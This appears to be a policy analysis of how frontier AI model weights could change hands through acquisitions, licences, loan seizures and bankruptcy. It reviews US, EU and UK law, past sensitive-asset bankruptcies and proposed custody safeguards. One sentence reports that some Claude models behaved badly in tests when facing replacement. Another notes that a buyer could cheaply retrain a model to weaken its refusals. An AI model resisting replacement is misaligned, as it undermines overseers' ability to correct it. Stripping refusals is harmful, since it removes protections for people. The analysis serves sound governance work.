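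If a buyer acquires the developer's shares, the company that trained the model still exists and SB 53 still applies to it. The new owner may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. A buyer that acquires only the weights is not a frontier developer under the act, because it did not train the model. Further training could make it one, but running the model, or retraining it lightly to weaken its refusals, would take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to qualify. The same applies to a licensee or a lender. The seller remains a frontier developer even if it no longer has a model or any staff.

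New York's legislature addressed changes of ownership in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. Someone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, while the seller kept none, would have become the developer for the purposes of the act. Neither a licensee nor a lender that only held a copy would have met that test. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so a newly formed buyer with no revenue would escape those duties even if it took the seller's place as developer.

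The revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare start-ups paperwork, but it works badly in an insolvency. A failing developer may drop below it just as its security budget runs out, and the buyer may never have been above it.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. A buyer that offered the model to European customers under its own brand would probably have these duties, although it does not clearly meet the definition because it did not develop the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification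 uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

The EU act would impose no duties on a buyer that kept the model outside Europe and used it in private, or on a lender that stored the file while looking for a purchaser. All three laws work best for a company that trains models and sells them openly, because regulators can use its customers, revenue and reputation to hold it to its duties.

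### A domestic shell company at the auction

Suppose a US developer with a model as capable at hacking as OpenAI's Astra enters Chapter 11. Four American investors form a Delaware company, which they own in equal shares, to bid $400 million for the weights. The company has no staff, no other business and no security record. It plans to run the model privately on rented machines in Texas.

CFIUS has no jurisdiction because no foreigner controls the buyer. It might still have none if some of the money came from abroad. A passive foreign investor in an American-managed fund generally does not make the fund foreign, and CFIUS can review a small stake in the business only if the stake carries rights listed in FIRRMA and the business handles sensitive technology or data. CFIUS can ask about undisclosed foreign investors, such as those that Character.AI's contract allowed for, but bankruptcy courts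 have no general duty to tell it about a sale.

Export law does not apply either, since the weights go from one American company to another. The letter to Anthropic uses the phrase "transfer (in-country)", but in the regulations this means a change of user or use within the same *foreign* country, so it does not cover this deal. Export law is also easier to satisfy than CFIUS in that it generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as American, even if foreigners own it. The buyer would have to consider export law before letting a foreign engineer handle the weights or sending them abroad, though many nationalities and destinations would need no licence.

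The buyer would probably not have to make a merger filing, even though its bid is three times the threshold. For deals up to roughly $535 million, the act requires a filing only if both sides are also above a certain size. No investor holds half the shares, so the new company counts as its own parent, and the cash it will spend on the purchase does not count towards its size. If it bid $600 million, it would have to file, but the agencies would find that it has no share of any AI market.

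The FTC has no order to enforce unless the developer misused data. SB 53 does not cover a company that has trained no models, the heavier New York duties do not cover a company without revenue, and the EU AI Act does not cover a model that stays in Texas for private use. The British government could act only if the weights had some connection with the UK. The buyer certainly needs only one approval, the bankruptcy judge's, and the judge has no statutory test for the danger of a model. Proposals for new approval rules are meant to close this gap.

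The table shows which of these controls apply to each route. "Same" means the same as for a purchase of assets.

| Control | Purchase of the company | Purchase of assets | Licence-and-hire deal | Seizure by a lender | Insolvency sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Foreign buyers | Foreign buyers, if the assets amount to a business | **Gap:** a bare licence | Foreign lenders, once they are likely to take control | Same; **gap:** domestic shell |
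| US export controls | Only if weights go abroad or to foreign staff | Only if weights go to a restricted country, user or use, or Commerce has sent a letter | Same | Same | Same; **gap:** domestic shell |
| US merger filing | Above the threshold; competition only | Above the threshold; competition only | **Gap:** non-exclusive licences | **Gap:** lenders exempt | Above the threshold, with a 15-day wait; **gap:** low prices and some new companies |
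| FTC deletion orders | Order stays with the company | Can bind the buyer as successor | Licensee's copy only if the order covers it | Uncertain | Same, if the order comes before the sale |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | Any buyer; filing compulsory in sensitive sectors | Any buyer, if there is a UK link and the government learns of the deal | Same; licences count | Possible, if the lender gains a right to use the weights | Same; **gap:** no duty to report |
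| Chinese technology export rules | Foreign buyers, if the technology came from China | Same test | Same test; know-how counts | Same test | Same test |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Duties stay with the company | **Gap:** main duties miss a buyer that has trained nothing or has little revenue | Duties stay with the old company | **Gap:** lender has no duties | Same |
| EU AI Act | Duties stay with the company | Probably applies if the buyer offers the model in the EU | Same | **Gap:** lender that only stores the file | Same; **gap:** private use outside the EU |

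## Bankruptcies of other sensitive assets

No US court has yet auctioned the weights of a frontier model, but US courts have overseen the sale of a battery maker with military customers, a worldwide fibre-optic network and the genetic data of about 13 million people. In each case, the buyer's identity mattered to people outside the bankruptcy. They had four means of control: selling the sensitive part separately, imposing conditions on the buyer, appointing an independent examiner, and requiring a licence to possess the asset. Weights are harder to control than these assets because they can be copied perfectly, lose market value within months and have abilities that nobody can determine by inspecting the file.

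The table lists five cases. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned nuclear power plants, is included because reactor licences bind every new owner.

| Case | Asset | Winning offer | Main concern | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toysmart, 2000–2001 | Customer list of an online toy shop | $50,000 to destroy the list | The shop had promised never to share the data | No buyer came forward; a Disney company paid for destruction | Almost 8 months from closure to final settlement |
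| Global Crossing, 2002–2003 | Fibre-optic network | $250m for 61.5% | One bidder's possible ties to China's government | That bidder withdrew; the other signed a security agreement | 20 months from filing to licence consent |
| A123 Systems, 2012–2013 | Batteries and battery technology | $256.6m, plus $2.25m for the government business | A Chinese buyer for technology developed with US public money | Separate sales; CFIUS cleared the larger one | About 3½ months from filing to clearance |
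| FirstEnergy Solutions, 2018–2020 | Three nuclear plants, among other power stations | None; creditors took over the company | Any new owner needs a regulator's consent | The regulator consented | 23 months from filing to exit |
| 23andMe, 2025 | Genetic data and a DNA-testing business | $305m | Sale without fresh consent from customers | The judge approved the sale over five states' objections | Under 4 months from sale motion to the end of the last stay |

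### A123 Systems: selling the sensitive part separately

A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company, made lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, power grids and military equipment. In August 2012 the Chinese car-parts group Wanxiang agreed to take an 80% stake in it, according to *Battery Maker A123 Sold at Auction to Chinese Firm* (Nunez, 2012). That deal collapsed, and A123 filed for bankruptcy in October. The US manufacturer Johnson Controls initially offered $125 million for the car battery business. *Skadden Represents A123 Before CFIUS* (Stone, 2013) reports that Wanxiang then won the auction with a bid of $256.6 million, beating a joint bid from Johnson Controls and the Japanese company NEC.

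Members of Congress objected that Wanxiang would get sensitive technology that US taxpayers had helped fund. The sale left out A123's government business, which Navitas Systems, an Illinois company, bought for $2.25 million. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Clearance of Controversial Transaction Demonstrates Focus on National Security Not Politics* suggests that the parties most likely split the business to make CFIUS approval easier, but leaves open whether officials had asked them to.

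The bankruptcy court approved both sales on 11 December 2012. A court's approval lets the estate sell but does not replace any other permission the buyer needs, so the contract made CFIUS approval a condition of closing (Automotive Fleet, 2012). According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, CFIUS had already begun its 30-day review, which it extended by 45 days. CFIUS cleared the purchase on 29 January 2013, seven weeks after the court's approval. Usually, the auction settles the buyer and price first, and the estate then keeps the business going while the regulator decides.

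The losing bidder can use that interval to oppose the sale. According to S&P Global, Johnson Controls said it was still interested if the government blocked Wanxiang, and the judge was "troubled" by what a US rival might be doing. Press reports cited by Cleary Gottlieb said that Johnson Controls had hired lobbyists to stir up opposition. A rival can give a regulator useful information about the winner, but it has an incentive to raise security concerns whether or not it believes them.

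The sale split A123 more by customer than by technology. Wanxiang got the technology and the factories, while Navitas got the government and military contracts, according to Physics Today's *Chinese company buys bankrupt US battery manufacturer* (2012). CFIUS evidently accepted this arrangement.

An AI developer's estate could sell its app, brand and weaker models to one buyer and its most capable model to another. It could not split up the model itself, because there is no reliable way to remove hacking skills from a weights file and sell the rest. The app's buyer would probably also take over servers and backups, so someone would have to find and erase every copy of the most capable model on them before the handover.

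A123's creditors lost little when its government business went to a different buyer, because that business brought in less than 1% of the total price. But a failed frontier developer's most dangerous model might well be its most valuable asset, and restricting who could buy it would reduce what creditors recovered. The estate would also have to work out which models to restrict. A smaller model trained on the outputs of a dangerous one may have acquired some of its abilities, and a company running out of money has little time to test everything it owns.

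### Global Crossing: conditions on the buyer

Global Crossing spent $7 billion on a fibre-optic network that linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. Hutchison Telecommunications, part of a Hong Kong conglomerate, and ST Telemedia, which is owned by Singapore's government, made a joint bid for it. According to Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002), creditors rejected the pair's first offer of $750 million for 79% of the company. In August they accepted an offer of $250 million for 61.5%, with each bidder paying half.

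The bankruptcy judge and regulators in Britain and the EU approved the deal, but CFIUS did not. The Defense Department and the FBI feared that Hutchison's possible ties to the Chinese government would compromise the network, according to WilmerHale (2003). Hutchison offered to distance itself from daily operations (Los Angeles Times, *Hutchison May Drop Its Deal for Global*), but that did not satisfy the officials. The government never formally prohibited the sale, but Hutchison withdrew on 30 April 2003, almost nine months after signing. ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half for another $125 million.

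The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also had to consent, because Global Crossing's subsidiaries held telecoms licences. The Justice Department and the FBI asked it to wait until the security agencies had finished. According to the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2003), ST Telemedia would nominate eight of the new company's ten directors, so the agencies still had a foreign state's company to deal with. They negotiated a security agreement, reproduced after the FCC's *Organizational Charts*. Its terms included the following:

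- Equipment for domestic US communications had to stay in the United States, and so did customers' stored communications and records.
- Within 30 days of closing, the company had to give the agencies a description of its US network, including the location of servers and routers and the software it used.
- A security officer had to approve visits to the equipment, normally on seven days' written notice, and keep records of them for two years.
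- An outside firm had to screen staff who could monitor communications or see customer data. The checks covered their finances, criminal records and references.
- The company had to keep records of its communications with ST Telemedia about security and certain other subjects for five years, and show them to an independent auditor on request.
- It could not give a foreign government access to customers' communications or data without consent from the Justice Department or a US court.

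The parties asked the FCC to make its consent depend on compliance with this agreement. On 8 October 2003, the FCC approved the licence transfers with conditions.

Much of this agreement would suit model weights. It regulated buildings, people and records, so the agencies did not need a complete list of what someone could do with the network. An agreement for weights could likewise specify the data centres, restrict which staff have access and require logs. These terms would be useful even if the model had undiscovered abilities.

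Rules on the custody of model weights would be harder to enforce than rules on a telecoms network. A telecoms company cannot secretly move its cables, and it needs licences and customers to make money from them. A holder of weights can copy the file to another machine while following the rules on the approved one. An auditor could check the logs of known servers but might never learn about the other machine.

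Delay would also cost more in a sale of model weights. The FCC's order came 14 months after the two bidders signed. Fibre-optic cables can earn money for decades, but a model that was among the best at the start of such a review might be far behind by the end. Bidders would therefore offer less, and creditors would press for a quicker and probably less thorough review.

### Toysmart and the origin of the privacy ombudsman

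The online toy shop Toysmart closed in May 2000 and advertised its customer database for sale in the *Wall Street Journal*. Its privacy policy had promised that personal information "is never shared with a third party". The FTC reported that TRUSTe, a non-profit that licensed its privacy seal to websites, had alerted it to a possible breach of that policy. The FTC sued to stop the sale, and so did the attorneys general of 42 states, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toysmart to Destroy Data, Be Paid*.

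In July the FTC agreed to a settlement that let Toysmart sell the list only together with its whole website, and only to a "Qualified Buyer" in a related market (FTC, 2000). The buyer had to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and could make material changes to it only with customers' opt-in consent. One FTC commissioner disagreed, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* that accepting the settlement "would place business concerns ahead of consumer privacy". Her objection was reasonable, because Toysmart had promised not to share the data with anyone, and even a buyer that met the FTC's conditions would be a third party.

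The bankruptcy court declined to approve the settlement in August. It thought the conditions might deter buyers and wanted to see first whether any would come forward, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. None did. In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The judge approved this but required Toysmart's lawyers to keep the list until the estate had satisfied all creditors' claims, as *FTC vs. Toysmart* (2001) explains.

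Paying for destruction removes the need to find a safe buyer. Destroying a toy shop's customer list was cheap, but anyone who wanted a frontier model destroyed would have to pay creditors what it could have sold for. Waiting would lower the price, because a model loses market value faster than it loses dangerous abilities, but the estate would have to store the weights securely in the meantime. The destruction would also have to cover every copy, including any that lawyers kept as evidence.

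Congress created the role of consumer privacy ombudsman in 2005, and lawyers commonly trace it to the Toysmart dispute. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer customers' personal information to unaffiliated parties, and that policy is in force when the company files for bankruptcy, the estate can sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. Before approving the sale, the court must appoint an ombudsman, consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws. The ombudsman cannot veto the sale.

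### 23andMe: what an examiner can achieve

In March 2025, the genetic-testing company 23andMe asked the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri to let it auction its assets. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts during the case, leaving about 13 million by the sale hearing in June. Hackers had obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and the resulting legal claims were probably the company's biggest financial burden. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion*, seven bidders took part in the May auction, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. The backup bidder, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up and funded by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki. TTAM later offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not raise its bid in a final round on 13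 June.

23andMe had wanted to hire its own "data representative", but federal and state officials pressed for an independent ombudsman, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025). The law professor Neil Richards became the ombudsman and filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June, six weeks after the judge ordered the appointment. He could not conclude with certainty that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy policies, or that it would not break other laws. His main recommendation was that 23andMe obtain separate consent from each customer. Alternatively, TTAM could take control of the data but not use any customer's until that customer agreed.

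Judge Brian Walsh rejected both ideas. He thought a consent requirement might make the $305 million deal collapse, and the company would probably respond with a different deal that needed no consent. He declined to give TTAM a legal duty to act in customers' best interests because nobody had the job of interpreting or enforcing it. He suggested taking that proposal to Congress and the state legislatures.

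The outside pressure still seems to have had some effect. TTAM agreed to terms similar to some of Richards' other recommendations, which made those recommendations unnecessary. It promised to keep the existing privacy policy, always let customers delete their data, withhold personal data from insurers and accept limits on future sales. It would also set up a privacy advisory board and report annually to state attorneys general, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Expects Sale to Former CEO Will Close in Coming Weeks* (2025). But the judge wrote that there was "nothing a court can do to ensure that customer data will be protected" after the sale closed, although TTAM would still be subject to legislation, regulation and lawsuits.

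An examiner for model weights would have a harder job than Richards, who worked mainly with policies, public statements and statutes. The examiner would have to run the model, probably with a team of specialists, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove there is none. Six weeks would be enough for useful tests if the examiner could start at once and the estate still had staff who knew the system. The examiner should run the tests on the estate's own servers, since sending the weights elsewhere would create another copy to guard.

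The rule for appointing a privacy examiner depends on the company's own privacy policy on the day it files for bankruptcy, and Walsh acknowledged that a company might loosen its policy just beforehand. A rule that depended on an AI developer's own safety policy would have the same weakness.

An examiner also needs to know what is for sale. When Spirit Airlines was winding down in May 2026, its bidding procedures listed "other intangible assets", a category too vague to show that the airline's internal data was on offer. In August, Google won an auction for that data, which included years of emails and chat messages, with a bid of $10 million (Lowenthal and Black, 2026, *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*). The backup bidder, the AI company Mercor, offered $7.5 million. Labour groups filed limited objections over employees' personal information. An AI developer's estate could describe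 model weights as vaguely as Spirit described its data.

### How the state consent laws failed

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the 23andMe sale. Many reached agreements or stopped actively opposing it. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors’ Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025) records that one group of states gave conditional consent partly because Wojcicki had founded and funded the buyer and would manage it, and partly because nobody would move or disclose customers' data. Their consent therefore depended on this buyer, and states reserved their objections to a sale to Regeneron.

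California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the sale. Their laws generally require a genetic-testing company to obtain a customer's separate consent before it transfers or discloses their genetic data. 23andMe avoided this requirement by restructuring the deal. On 14 June it chose to put the data into a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary to TTAM.

Walsh held that moving the data to a wholly owned subsidiary in order to continue the business did not require fresh consent. Selling the subsidiary did not require it either, because the state laws did not regulate who owned a testing company. He added that 23andMe could have avoided even the internal transfer by making TTAM its owner under a reorganisation plan. By the company's estimate, that would have cost at least $20 million more, and TTAM's additional privacy promises would not have applied. Quinn Emanuel, one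 of the law firms on TTAM's side, called its approach "a winning litigation and deal strategy".

California tried to stop the closing while it appealed. A court paused the sale on 8 July, but the Eighth Circuit refused to extend the pause, which expired on 12 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*.

The same manoeuvre could defeat a law that required approval only for a "transfer" of model weights. A developer could put the weights in a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary's shares. To prevent this, the law would have to cover changes in control of the company that holds the weights.

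Walsh also rejected an argument based on section 959(b), which the states opposing Character.AI's platform sale partly rely on. In his view, the duty to follow state law covers managing and operating property, not selling it outside the ordinary course of business. His opinion supports Character.AI's position on this point, though it does not bind the Delaware court.

### Nuclear plants: a licence that binds every holder

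Walsh's opinion gave more support to laws that restrict who may receive an asset. He rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy freed it from state restrictions on selling personal data. The Bankruptcy Code expressly overrides many transfer restrictions when property enters the estate, but it has no equally broad override for sales by a for-profit company's estate. Walsh pointed out that general laws restrict transfers of firearms, controlled substances and human organs, and he saw no sign that Congress meant to exempt bankrupt sellers from them.

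Nuclear reactors are subject to a particularly strict version of this rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to possess or operate a commercial reactor, and it cannot transfer that licence without the NRC's written consent. The requirement also covers indirect transfers through a change of control, so a company cannot avoid it by selling the subsidiary that holds the licence. Under the NRC's rules, a lender with a claim on a reactor cannot take possession until it has a licence.

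FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned three nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for Chapter 11 in March 2018. Its reorganisation plan gave ownership of the company to its creditors instead of selling the reactors to a bidder. The licence transfers still needed consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which assesses whether a new licence holder has the technical ability and the money to operate a plant safely. The NRC consented in December 2019, and the company left bankruptcy as Energy Harbor in February 2020.

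If possessing dangerous weights required a licence, an unlicensed buyer could not lawfully take the file even if nobody objected to the sale. Under the other levers, an official or objector usually has to notice a deal and intervene. The licensing rule could apply equally to an auction winner, a lender, a licensee of the model and a newly formed company. It would also bind a stranger who obtained a stray copy, which a contract would not.

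A licence would make secret copies illegal and deter companies with something to lose, but the copies would still be difficult to find. Inspectors can count nuclear fuel and notice if an assembly is missing, whereas copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the inventory looks complete.

The law would also have to define which models need a licence. Tests of a model can miss abilities that a better prompt or further training would bring out, so they are less reliable than the instruments that measure uranium enrichment. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. The requirement also could not depend on how a model ranks against others, because a model keeps its abilities after better ones are released.

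Creditors also could not wait nearly two years for approval while the weights lost value, so a licensing body would probably need to approve potential holders before a developer failed. Existing frontier developers would be the most likely to qualify because they already have secure data centres and specialist staff. But they are also the buyers that competition authorities would be most reluctant to let acquire a failed rival's models.

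## Proposed safeguards for the transfer of dangerous models

No US law requires a licence to possess model weights, so frontier developers have themselves accepted most of the terms on who may take over their models. There are few such terms, and they were written for a solvent company.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's charter comes closest to a promise to step aside. In it, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Keeping that promise could send OpenAI's staff, and perhaps its models, to another developer. But OpenAI's own failure would not trigger the promise, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's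 what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026).

OpenAI's most concrete terms on a sale are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed during its restructuring that year. A nonprofit controls the company that runs OpenAI's business, and must give written approval before that company sells material assets or agrees to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in investment contracts usually means a merger or a sale of the whole company. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and an incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to study the deal at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware obtained advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

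The California memorandum does not mention bankruptcy. In Chapter 11 its terms might work for a while, because directors chosen by the nonprofit would still run the company. A Chapter 7 trustee would answer to the court instead, and courts do not normally require shareholder consent for a section 363 sale. The duty to notify California arises only when the nonprofit is about to consent, so a sale without that consent would not require notice. The list of events that require notice also omits asset sales, so OpenAI might be able to sell a single model with the nonprofit's approval and without telling the attorney general.

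Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic reasoned that some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have interests of their own. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

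The preservation commitment does not cover a sale, merger or insolvency. If someone bought Anthropic's shares, the company would continue to exist and the promise would stand until the new owner withdrew it. If Anthropic sold its models and dissolved, the minimum period would end. In a Chapter 7 case, the company still legally exists while the trustee sells its property, but the trustee could probably ignore the promise because it is a public statement, not a contract. The commitment also makes an insolvency harder to manage, because the archive grows with every release and a trustee would have to guard, sell or delete each model in it.

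The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on risk reports, external review and governance, and an appendix on competitors. It has no chapter or appendix on the company's sale or insolvency, though it could mention either elsewhere. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. None of the three companies is known for promising anything about its weights in either event, but such a clause could exist without having attracted attention.

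Anthropic's share structure protects it better against an unwanted buyer than against its creditors. The company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, while an independent trust elects most of the board. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus warns that this could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder. Bankruptcy would weaken these powers, because creditors rank ahead of shareholders.

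If Anthropic failed, its biggest creditors would probably include the cloud companies that run its models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage". These companies would then have working copies of the weights on their premises and a large financial interest in who bought them. Failure is a remote prospect, since Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026.

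### Approving each new holder

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation, which would require a developer of frontier AI to satisfy a regulator before going ahead. In discussing theft, it argues that getting hold of a model's weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense. If that is right, a rule that makes developers get approval should also cover anyone who buys a model instead of training it.

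Such a rule would set a capability threshold and apply to anyone who gained control of weights above it, whether by buying shares or assets, taking a licence or enforcing a loan. A bankruptcy court could not simply sell the weights free of the rule, because it would be a condition on the buyer rather than an interest in the property. Spencer Fane makes a similar point about privacy statutes, which a section 363 sale may not override.

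The main drawback is concentration, since most of the companies likely to qualify are the failed developer's competitors. A regulator could reduce this by publishing its criteria early, to give new companies time to hire a security team and qualify. It could also license some organisations to store weights without running them. That would widen the choice of custodians but do little for creditors, since an organisation that cannot use a model will not pay much for it.

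An approval requirement would also give officials a say in who may own the most capable models, and those officials might favour political allies. Written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal would help limit this. The commerce secretary's June 2026 order against Anthropic gave no evidence for the risk it cited, so Congress would have to write these protections into the law rather than leave them to the agency.

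### Planning for failure while there is money

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US banks to file plans for their own failure, often called living wills. A similar plan for a frontier developer could list every copy of its dangerous models, the people and keys needed to access them, the licensees, and the buyers likely to win approval. It should also specify who can order an emergency shutdown. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a direct line to cloud operators, who can switch off the hardware at the developer's request. In an insolvency, the cloud operator needs to know whose request to accept once the developer's managers have left.

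Under Dodd-Frank, a bank's living will does not bind a bankruptcy court, and a developer's would be no stronger unless Congress gave it more force. A developer's plan would also go out of date faster, because developers copy weights far more often than banks reorganise their subsidiaries. But even an old inventory of copies would save a trustee days of searching while staff are leaving. Regulators could also run drills, for example by asking the developer to find and lock every copy over a weekend.

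The plan needs money that creditors cannot reach. Hilco Global's *When It Rains, It Pours*, a guide for lenders, warns that there will probably be little money to run a sale once a borrower has defaulted. One solution is a letter of credit, under which a bank promises to pay for custody if the developer fails. Courts generally treat such a payment as the bank's own money, so it stays outside the bankruptcy estate. Owners of nuclear reactors similarly have to show that they can pay for decommissioning.

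The risk of a large liability is another reason to arrange the money in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most frontier start-ups and leave victims only partly compensated. The paper suggested that Anthropic might be able to raise more money, and Anthropic now has several times $20 billion in cash, but smaller developers do not. An accident that showed a model was dangerous could therefore also bankrupt its developer and put the model's weights up for sale.

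*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) proposes holding developers liable for catastrophic damage if they release weights or fail to secure them. Compulsory insurance for those who release weights would cost more for models with greater biological capabilities, but insurers have no history of such catastrophes on which to base premiums. A custody bond could be introduced first, because the cost of guarding a few hundred servers for six months is much easier to estimate.

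### Special administration and public purchase

Ordinary insolvency officials work mainly for creditors. Under Britain's special administration regimes for some essential industries, the administrator's first duty is to keep the service running. The energy supplier Bulb spent more than a year in such a regime from November 2021, with government funding, until a competitor took over its customers. A similar regime for frontier developers would have to put secure custody first, then continuity for hospitals and other customers that depended on the model, then creditors. Secure custody and continuity can conflict, because a model has to stay decrypted on many machines to serve customers.

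US law has a partial model in its rules for bankrupt railroads. The US Trustee chooses the railroad's trustee from a list supplied by the secretary of transportation. For many decisions, the trustee and the court must consider the public interest as well as the interests of creditors and shareholders. Congress could add similar rules for AI developers, with the trustee chosen from a list of people who know how to run a secure data centre. Since these rules would be part of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee could not reject them the way trustees can reject burdensome contracts.

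Lenders would object that the law takes their collateral to pay for a public benefit, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. The law could avoid much of this dispute by covering only loans made after it passed, so that lenders could set their prices accordingly. Taxpayers would still have to fund the company if the bond ran out.

Under a public right of first purchase, the government could match the winning bid within a fixed period. French local authorities have a comparable right over some property sales. The safeguard would work even if no approved private buyer wanted the model, and creditors would still receive the full bid. However, bidders would hesitate to spend money on examining a model that the state could take after they had won. The estate could pay a displaced winner a fee, as it does when a stalking-horse bidder loses.

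State power is the harder problem because a model that can break into hardened systems is worth a great deal to a government with its own hacking agencies, which could use it with less outside scrutiny than any other buyer. Congress could allow the government only to store or delete the model and give an independent body part of the decryption key. These measures would prevent casual misuse, but the public would have trouble detecting a secret decision to run the model. It would be safer to let the government pay for the model's deletion without keeping a copy, and this would still compensate creditors.

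### Escrow, licences and loans

Developers could adopt three other safeguards without waiting for Congress, the first of which is escrow. Software customers have long asked vendors to deposit source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the vendor fails. Escrow for dangerous weights would instead keep the file locked until a suitable buyer appeared. The custodian does not need a copy of the file, which would be one more target for thieves. The developer could encrypt its archive and split the key among five organisations, so that any three could rebuild the key but two could learn nothing from their parts.

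Escrow cannot control copies that are already running, and it is vulnerable in bankruptcy. If the contract locked the developer out when it filed for bankruptcy, a court could treat the lockout as an unenforceable termination clause. It would be better to divide the decryption key while the company is financially healthy and make its release depend on the buyer's security. Even then, the trustee could argue that the key is estate property and ask the court to order its return.

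Licences could require the licensee to delete the weights if an unapproved owner takes it over. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with frontier models, recommends licence terms that let the developer restrict a model in extraordinary circumstances. OpenAI relied on a change-of-control term when it threatened to withdraw its models from Cursor. Customers may be reluctant to build a business on a model that could be withdrawn, so *Deployment Corrections* also suggests offering a substitute, such as an earlier model.

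If the licensee goes bankrupt, a term requiring it to delete the model will probably fail unless something other than the insolvency triggers it. If the developer goes bankrupt, a licensee that keeps its rights under section 365(n) should keep the duty to delete as well, provided that the model's buyer also acquires the right to enforce that duty.

The third safeguard would restrict loans secured by model weights. Frontier developers do borrow against their assets. In 2025 xAI issued $3 billion of secured notes at 12.5% interest (Davis Polk, *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*). It also took a $2 billion loan that gave lenders a first claim on collateral (Davis Polk, *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*). Neither announcement lists the collateral, so it is not publicly known whether Grok's weights were included. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX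 IPO Nears* reported in March 2026 that X and xAI would repay their debt in full.

A lender could have a claim on the proceeds from selling a model's weights but not be allowed to take the weights themselves unless a regulator had approved the lender to hold them. This rule could achieve most of the benefit of a complete ban on pledging weights, though a ban would be simpler. Officials might find such loans in public records. The Nebraska Society of Certified Public Accountants explains that a lender can secure its priority over AI-generated material by filing a short notice called a UCC-1. The same should apply to weights, although many notices cover all of a borrower's assets without listing them.

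Restricting who can buy the weights would make borrowing dearer, because lenders would recover less after a default. Suppose a one-year loan has a 5% chance of default, and the lender could earn 4% safely elsewhere. If *r* is the interest rate and *R* is the share of the loan recovered after a default, the lender breaks even when

0.95 × (1 + *r*) + 0.05 × *R* = 1.04

If the lender would recover 60% of the loan in a default, it needs to charge about 6.3% interest. If the rule reduces recovery to 40%, the lender needs to charge about 7.4%. On a $2 billion loan, the difference is $21 million a year. A company with billions in revenue can afford that, but the increase is larger for weak borrowers. At a 20% chance of default, the same fall in recovery would add five percentage points to the rate.

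The table shows how each proposal would probably fare in a US bankruptcy, first as a private promise or contract and then as a federal statute.

| Proposal | As a promise or contract | As a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of new holders | Trustee can usually reject it, leaving a claim for damages | Binds trustee and buyer |
| Wind-down plan | Useful information, but not binding | Company must file one; binds the court only if the law provides for it |
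| Special administration | Not possible by contract | Applies from the start of the case |
| Public right of first purchase | Trustee may reject it, or the sale may remove it | Binds the estate, if the government pays |
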